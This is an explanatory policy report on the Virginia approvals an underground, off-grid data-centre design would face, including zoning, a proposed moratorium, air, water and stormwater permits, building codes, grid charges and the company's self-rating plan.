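Even the largest developers are giving up on some contested sites. In October, Amazon dropped its plans for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn after residents and elected officials fought them (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

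Two very large projects failed in neighbouring Prince William County in a single week in July (Wittenberg, 2026, *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia’s data center capital*). Opponents of the first, the Digital Gateway, had sued in January 2024, and the county had spent $1.72 million on the case by the time it stopped defending the project in April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The second was Dulles South, a 2,000-acre proposal whose developers wanted the county to change its long-term land-use plan so they could build on mostly agricultural and residential land (Royal Examiner). The supervisors refused, and some spoke of avoiding "piecemeal development" (Kraft, 2026, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*).

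In September the Prince William board also voted unanimously to end automatic approvals, Lewis reports in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*. The county had allowed data centres by right inside a special zone.

Burial would not have answered the objection to Dulles South, because a buried data centre on farmland is still an industrial use. The small plot would have helped more, because a developer can look for 30 acres within land that a county already sets aside for industry, while a 2,000-acre site will almost always include land that isn't.

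The Digital Gateway bordered the Manassas battlefield, and putting its data centres underground would have protected the view. But digging a pit 15 metres deep destroys any archaeological remains there, so preservationists might have opposed an underground design too.

### A three-year moratorium

In October 2026 Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator from Loudoun, proposed a three-year data centre moratorium across Virginia. From 1 July 2027, Senate Bill 843 would stop counties and cities from rezoning land for data centres, issuing special-use permits for them or approving their site and development plans (Scott, 2026, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*). It would also block state permits for new data centres and related energy infrastructure (Krishnan, 2026, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*), which could include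 a private power plant for a Renaissance site.

The bill's stated purpose is to give Virginia time to plan for data centres' effects on the grid, transmission lines and electricity customers, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). A developer of the Renaissance System could reasonably argue that a site with no grid connection causes none of these problems, but none of the reports on the bill mentions an exemption for such sites.

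An earlier proposal, House Bill 1515 from Delegate Irene Shin, would suit an off-grid developer better. It would pause approvals where requests for energy connections remain unfulfilled, according to Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026). A developer who never requests a connection might avoid the pause. A House subcommittee postponed the bill until the 2027 session.

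A statewide moratorium would be on firmer legal ground than Loudoun's pause, because the state can withdraw powers it has given counties. Whether it will pass is uncertain. Governor Abigail Spanberger stopped short of a moratorium in her September proposals, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026). But support for one is bipartisan. Glen Sturtevant, a Republican state senator, has asked her for an executive order to halt approvals immediately, as reported in WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium*. Channing Blackwell calls Renaissance a "purple design" for both parties, but Virginia's opposition to data centres also includes members of both.

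### The approvals, in order

The table covers a full-size site with its own power plant. The times are rough estimates for a large project, counted from when it files a complete application, and several reviews can run at the same time. DEQ is Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality, and the SCC is the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities.

| Approval | Who decides | Rough time | Effect of burial |
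|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special-use permit | County board | About a year, longer if the applicant agrees | Eases objections to height and appearance |
| Site plan | County staff | 3–9 months | Mixed |
| Noise study | County, from the applicant's study | 1–3 months, during the rezoning | Quietens the halls but not the coolers |
| Air permit | DEQ | 6–18 months | None, or slightly worse |
| Power generation | SCC, where its approval is necessary | 9–12 months | None |
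| Groundwater | DEQ, in eastern Virginia | A year or more | Worse |
| Erosion and stormwater | County and DEQ | 2–6 months | Worse during construction, better afterwards |
| Blasting | Local fire marshal | Weeks | Worse |
| Building and fire codes | County building official and fire marshal | 3–12 months | Worse |

Building underground removes none of these approvals. A surface data centre with its own power plant needs most of them too, but it may not need to blast or pump groundwater. Renaissance would save time only if fewer people objected or sued. The saving could be large, since the Digital Gateway spent about two and a half years in court. Nobody has asked a Virginia county to approve a buried data centre of this size, so there is no evidence of how neighbours would react.

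### What burial makes easier

The rezoning is the approval most likely to stop the project. A developer first meets county planners, then files drawings, traffic estimates and a list of promises called proffers, which bind the landowner if the county's board of supervisors accepts them. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The board then holds its own hearing and votes. State law gives it twelve months to decide unless the applicant agrees to wait longer.

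Here burial has real advantages. The halls add nothing to the skyline, and the public may be able to walk over some of them. Burial could also help with limits on floor area. Planners divide a building's total floor area by the area of its plot to get the floor area ratio. Two full levels on 30 acres give

60 ÷ 30 = 2,

whereas industrial zones in the region commonly allow ratios between about 0.5 and 1. If a county leaves underground floors out of this calculation, a developer can fit far more computing on the plot than in a surface building. If the county counts them, the site needs special permission.

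Noise is harder to settle. In March 2026, Virginia's legislature passed a bill that requires a sound study before a county approves a rezoning or special permit for a large data centre. VPAP's *SB94* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, describes the measure as law and puts the threshold at 100 MW. The study must cover homes and schools within 500 feet (152 metres) of the boundary. A house 152 metres from the reference site's boundary would be about 326 metres from the centre of the plot. The coolers would be about as loud there as a conversation, unless they ran slowly.

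The threshold could matter to a company that plans to build in modules, because a first module of 90 MW would fall below it. The version of the bill that first passed the Senate also exempted some expansions of approved sites if they added no more than 100 MW. If the final law kept that exemption, an owner might be able to build a large site in steps without this study. Counties would keep their zoning powers and could still ask for the study.

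The same law lets counties ask for studies of water, farmland and historic sites, according to MultiState (2026). Another bill passed in 2026 requires industrial applicants to estimate their yearly water use so that a county can consider it before approving a project. An underground site with sealed cooling loops could submit a very low estimate, but so could a surface data centre with the same coolers.

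### What it leaves alone

Building underground does not reduce pollution from a power plant. In Northern Virginia, a plant that could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year generally counts as a major source. The permit proposed for Adams Fork in West Virginia allows almost twice that. For a major source, DEQ requires strict controls and a computer model of the pollution that neighbours would breathe. The owner may also have to pay for reductions elsewhere to offset the new emissions.

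Hiding the exhausts could make this permit harder to get. Tall stacks release fumes high enough for the wind to dilute them, while vents near the ground leave more pollution close to the site. A developer who wanted to hide a gas plant might therefore need cleaner equipment or a larger buffer of empty land.

Taxes do not depend on whether the building is underground either. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment. At Northern Virginia's rate of 6%, the exemption would save the reference site about $1.8 billion each time it bought $30.8 billion of computers. According to MultiState, the state Senate wanted to abolish the exemption in 2026, while the House wanted to keep it for data centres that met environmental conditions.

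In June the Senate considered keeping the exemption and charging for diesel generators instead. The proposed fee was $35 to $45 per kilowatt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The expected revenue suggests a yearly charge. For 1,200 MW of backup diesels, it would come to

1,200,000 kW × $35–45 = $42–54 million a year.

An off-grid developer might need those generators in case the gas stopped, so leaving the grid might not avoid this kind of fee.

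Once the site is running, traffic would also be much the same as at a surface site, with staff, deliveries and replacement racks.

### What it makes harder

During construction, traffic would be far heavier than at a surface site, because about 425 full trucks would leave every working day for two years. The county could limit their hours and routes as a condition of approval. The soil and rock also need somewhere to go. Spread 3 metres deep, the loose material from the reference site would cover

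2.5 million m³ ÷ 3 m ≈ 830,000 m²,

or about 200 acres, almost seven times the area of the site. Compaction would reduce this somewhat. A quarry or another construction project might take some of the material, but any new disposal site would need its own erosion controls and perhaps its own zoning approval.

Groundwater rules depend on location. In eastern Virginia, including the parts of Fairfax and Prince William counties east of Interstate 95, anyone who withdraws 300,000 gallons or more in a month generally needs a state permit. That is a continuous flow of 7 gallons a minute, less than many garden hoses deliver. Temporary pumping for construction is usually exempt, but permanent drains around a buried hall may not be.

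The state is unlikely to become more relaxed about groundwater use. In August, Perry and the Republican senator Richard Stuart asked for a special legislative session on groundwater after a state study warned that supplies in eastern Virginia were limited. Large new industrial withdrawals may be hard to sustain there, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia’s Data Center Boom*. Ashburn and Manassas lie outside the permit area, but a county there could still ask for a groundwater study, and neighbours could sue if their wells ran dry.

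Blasting requires a state-certified blaster and a permit from the local fire marshal. The contractor normally photographs nearby houses beforehand, measures the vibration from each blast and limits the charge. The paperwork takes weeks rather than months. The greater risk to the schedule is that repeated complaints lead the county to restrict blasting hours.

Virginia's building code follows a national model code with special rules for floors used by people more than 30 feet below the exit level. The lower floor in the reference site's 15-metre pit would be about 46 feet down, so it would need sprinklers, smoke control, backup power and a fire-resistant structure. Below 60 feet, the model code also requires at least two separate fire compartments on each deep floor, which would apply to the four-level version of the site in a 25-metre pit.

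The model fire code also restricts large lithium-ion battery rooms deep below ground, which is another reason to put the batteries on the surface. An engineer can propose a different arrangement if it is equally safe, but the building official has to accept it. Since few officials have reviewed anything like a 60-acre underground computer hall, the developer should expect several rounds of questions and perhaps an independent fire study.

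### Would a site need stormwater ponds?

Salivio reports that Renaissance would avoid the stormwater ponds that contain "contaminants from fossil fuel and industrial activity". Virginia's rules also cover rain running off roofs and roads, which erodes streams and carries phosphorus into the Chesapeake Bay. Developers who disturb an acre or more of land generally need a construction stormwater permit and a plan to control runoff after construction, whether or not the site burns fuel.

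The rules do not insist on a permanent pond. A developer can instead use planted roofs, permeable paving, underground tanks or beds of soil that soak up rain. A buried building with 3 metres of soil on top is well suited to this. A storm that occurs about once in ten years in Northern Virginia brings around 120 mm of rain in a day, so over the whole plot it would drop

121,400 m² × 0.12 m ≈ 14,600 m³.

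If 15% of the soil's volume is empty pore space, a layer 3 metres deep can hold 450 mm of rain, nearly four times as much. So a Renaissance site could plausibly meet Virginia's runoff limits without a permanent pond.

Soil already soaked by a wet winter cannot absorb much more rain, and the waterproof roof underneath stops the water from sinking further. The owner would need drains to empty the soil between storms and somewhere to send the water. Access roads and equipment pads would also shed rain. With 11 to 17 acres of coolers on the surface, much of the area meant to be lawn might be machinery and concrete, unless the designer put gravel or plants beneath the fans.

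Fuel would bring back the contaminants the company wants to avoid. Large diesel tanks must stand inside walls or basins that can catch a leak. Rain also collects there, and staff must check it for oil before releasing it. A power plant that makes steam usually also needs an industrial stormwater permit.

During construction, the claim fails on the state's own rules. Where runoff comes from three acres or more of disturbed ground, Virginia normally requires a sediment basin, a temporary pond in which mud settles out. The basin must hold 134 cubic yards for each acre that drains into it. For 30 acres that is

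30 × 134 ≈ 4,000 cubic yards,

or about 3,100 cubic metres. The pit would catch much of its own rain, but crews would still have to pump out the muddy water and let it settle or filter it before it reached a stream. A fair version of the company's claim would therefore be that a finished site with clean power may not need a permanent pond.

### Leaving the grid

An off-grid site would avoid the wait for a grid connection, which can be very long in Loudoun. Dominion Energy, the local utility, told the developer Vantage that it could not supply a campus in Sterling until 2040, so Vantage runs the campus on gas turbines around the clock, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

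But the turbines brought months of complaints about high-pitched noise and emissions. In November the supervisors approved a new Dominion substation after the utility promised to supply the campus in about two years. Vantage would then dismantle the turbines, so the grid connection would remove the source of the neighbours' complaints. A Renaissance site with gas engines would face the same complaints, though one with quiet, clean generation might not.

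Leaving the grid would also avoid a new set of charges. A 2025 law required the SCC to consider whether large electricity users should have their own customer class, according to McGuireWoods' *2025 Data Center Policy Report* (2025). In November 2025, the SCC approved a class for Dominion customers with loads of 25 MW or more, starting in January 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and at least 60% of the generation capacity, even if they use less.

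The rule stops a data centre from leaving other customers to pay for lines it never uses. It affects speculative projects most, since a developer might reserve 1,000 MW and find tenants for only half of it. An off-grid developer would avoid the contract but take on the same risk directly, by paying for power plants that might sit idle. MultiState reports that the legislature also passed a bill in 2026 to recover the cost of new generating capacity from large users. Dominion's customers would bear that cost, so an off-grid site should avoid it too.

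In exchange, the developer takes on the approvals that a utility would normally handle. These depend on the source of power:

- A gas plant needs an air permit and probably a new pipeline. Federal regulators approve pipelines that cross state lines, and the SCC oversees many of those within Virginia.
- Solar panels on 45 square miles would need zoning approval for an area far larger than the data centre, possibly from several counties.
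- A reactor needs a licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can take years.
- Hydrogen needs safety approvals for its storage and for any pipeline that supplies it.

The SCC also approves power plants, but its role is less certain where a plant serves only its owner. If a separate company owned the plant and sold electricity to the data centre, or if the data centre resold it to tenants, regulators might treat the seller as a utility. The Renaissance System proposes licensing its design to several partners at each site, so this question would need to be settled before anyone signed a power contract.

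In a Christopher Newport University poll, 63% of Virginians wanted new data centres to get their energy from renewable or nuclear sources, according to Cardinal News. Renaissance seems to promise this kind of power, and the company could use the result to support its case if it named such a source.

### West Virginia and Texas

A 2025 West Virginia law makes it much easier to supply data centres with private power. Power plants in certified "microgrid districts" can supply them without the usual regulation of electricity rates, and counties and towns cannot apply their zoning, noise and land-use rules to certified projects. Developers deal with the state instead, and still need an air permit, as the Monarch campus does.

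Burying a data centre would do little to help a developer get permits in Virginia, because local officials could not reject a certified surface building for its looks. The developer would need another reason to pay for burial, such as protection or goodwill.

Texas counties have little power over land use, and a data centre outside city limits often needs no rezoning. An owner can generate electricity for the site without first proving to the state that the plant is needed, though a gas plant still needs an air permit. Texas also has rules for loads of 75 MW or more that connect to its main grid, including requirements to cut demand in emergencies. A fully off-grid site would avoid most of these rules.

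Opposition is growing in Texas as well. Hill County, south of Dallas, approved a one-year pause on data centres in May over concerns about water and quality of life, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). The county may struggle to enforce the pause because its powers are limited. Renaissance's permitting advantages are therefore most valuable in Virginia, where local boards can refuse a building because of how it looks but are now also the hardest to persuade.

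### A seller that rates its own product

Salivio reports that The Renaissance System wants its planned rating system to support consistency at local, state and national levels. Salivio does not say what the system would measure or who would award the ratings.

Established schemes separate these roles to different degrees. LEED, the best-known American rating for green buildings, comes from the US Green Building Council, a non-profit whose members vote on new versions. A related organisation, Green Business Certification Inc., reviews each project's documents and awards points in areas such as energy, water and materials. Many members build or supply green buildings, so the council has some commercial interests, but no single company sets the test for its own product.

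The Uptime Institute's four Tiers rate how well a data centre can keep running through maintenance and faults. At Tier III, staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the computers, and at Tier IV a single failure should not shut them down either. Uptime writes the standard and charges to certify data centres against it, but it does not sell a competing data centre design. It can certify the drawings first, though that award lapses after two years, and its engineers test the completed building before certifying it.

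The Renaissance System would have a stronger conflict of interest than either, because it would earn licence fees from the sites it rated, and a poor score would hurt its sales. The plan as reported would also limit the scale to deployments of the company's own intellectual property, so a county could use it to compare one Renaissance site with another, but not with a quieter or cleaner conventional building.

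The company could fix much of this by letting an outside body write the criteria, opening the scale to other designs and paying independent engineers to measure the site. Useful measurements would include the highest ground vibration during construction and, over at least a year of operation, night-time noise at the boundary, pollution from every exhaust and water drawn from all sources. A full year is needed because coolers are loudest in summer. The public should be able to read all the results, including the bad ones.

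Even a good rating would have no legal force by itself. DEQ cannot accept a company's score in place of an air permit, and a building official must check the drawings against the code. A county that wanted a firm promise would do better to seek a proffer that the site will stay below a stated noise level and never burn gas. The county could enforce the proffer against whoever owned the land.

### What could be signed by March 2027

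The company can meet its target of first agreements by the end of March 2027 if "agreement" means a design licence, a preliminary deal with an investor, a contract for engineering studies or an option to buy land. Such documents can be only a few pages long, and buyers usually make land deals conditional on rezoning so that they can withdraw if a county refuses.

The General Assembly meets in January, and in odd-numbered years its session usually ends around the end of February. Investors will be negotiating while legislators debate whether any data centre can win approval after July. A cautious investor would wait for the outcome or insist on a clause that returns the money if a moratorium passes.

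Suppose a developer signs for a Virginia site in March 2027. Boreholes, a preliminary design and the application might take six to nine months. If the rezoning then took a year, the vote would come in late 2028, and the site plan, stormwater and building approvals could take until the middle of 2029. Digging would then take two years, although crews could start fitting out some modules before the whole pit was finished. An application in Loudoun could take longer, because the county will have a backlog when its pause ends.

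If Senate Bill 843 became law, that developer would have less than four months between the signing and the start of the moratorium. A rezoning takes longer than that in a county that follows the usual steps, so the earliest vote would be in July 2030.

A demonstration of around 10 MW would have a better chance of getting a permit. It would be well below the 100 MW threshold for the state noise study, and it would need only a shallow pit and a small power plant. A moratorium on data centres would still apply to it, but a developer could build it in West Virginia or Texas and invite Virginia's supervisors to hear how much noise it makes.
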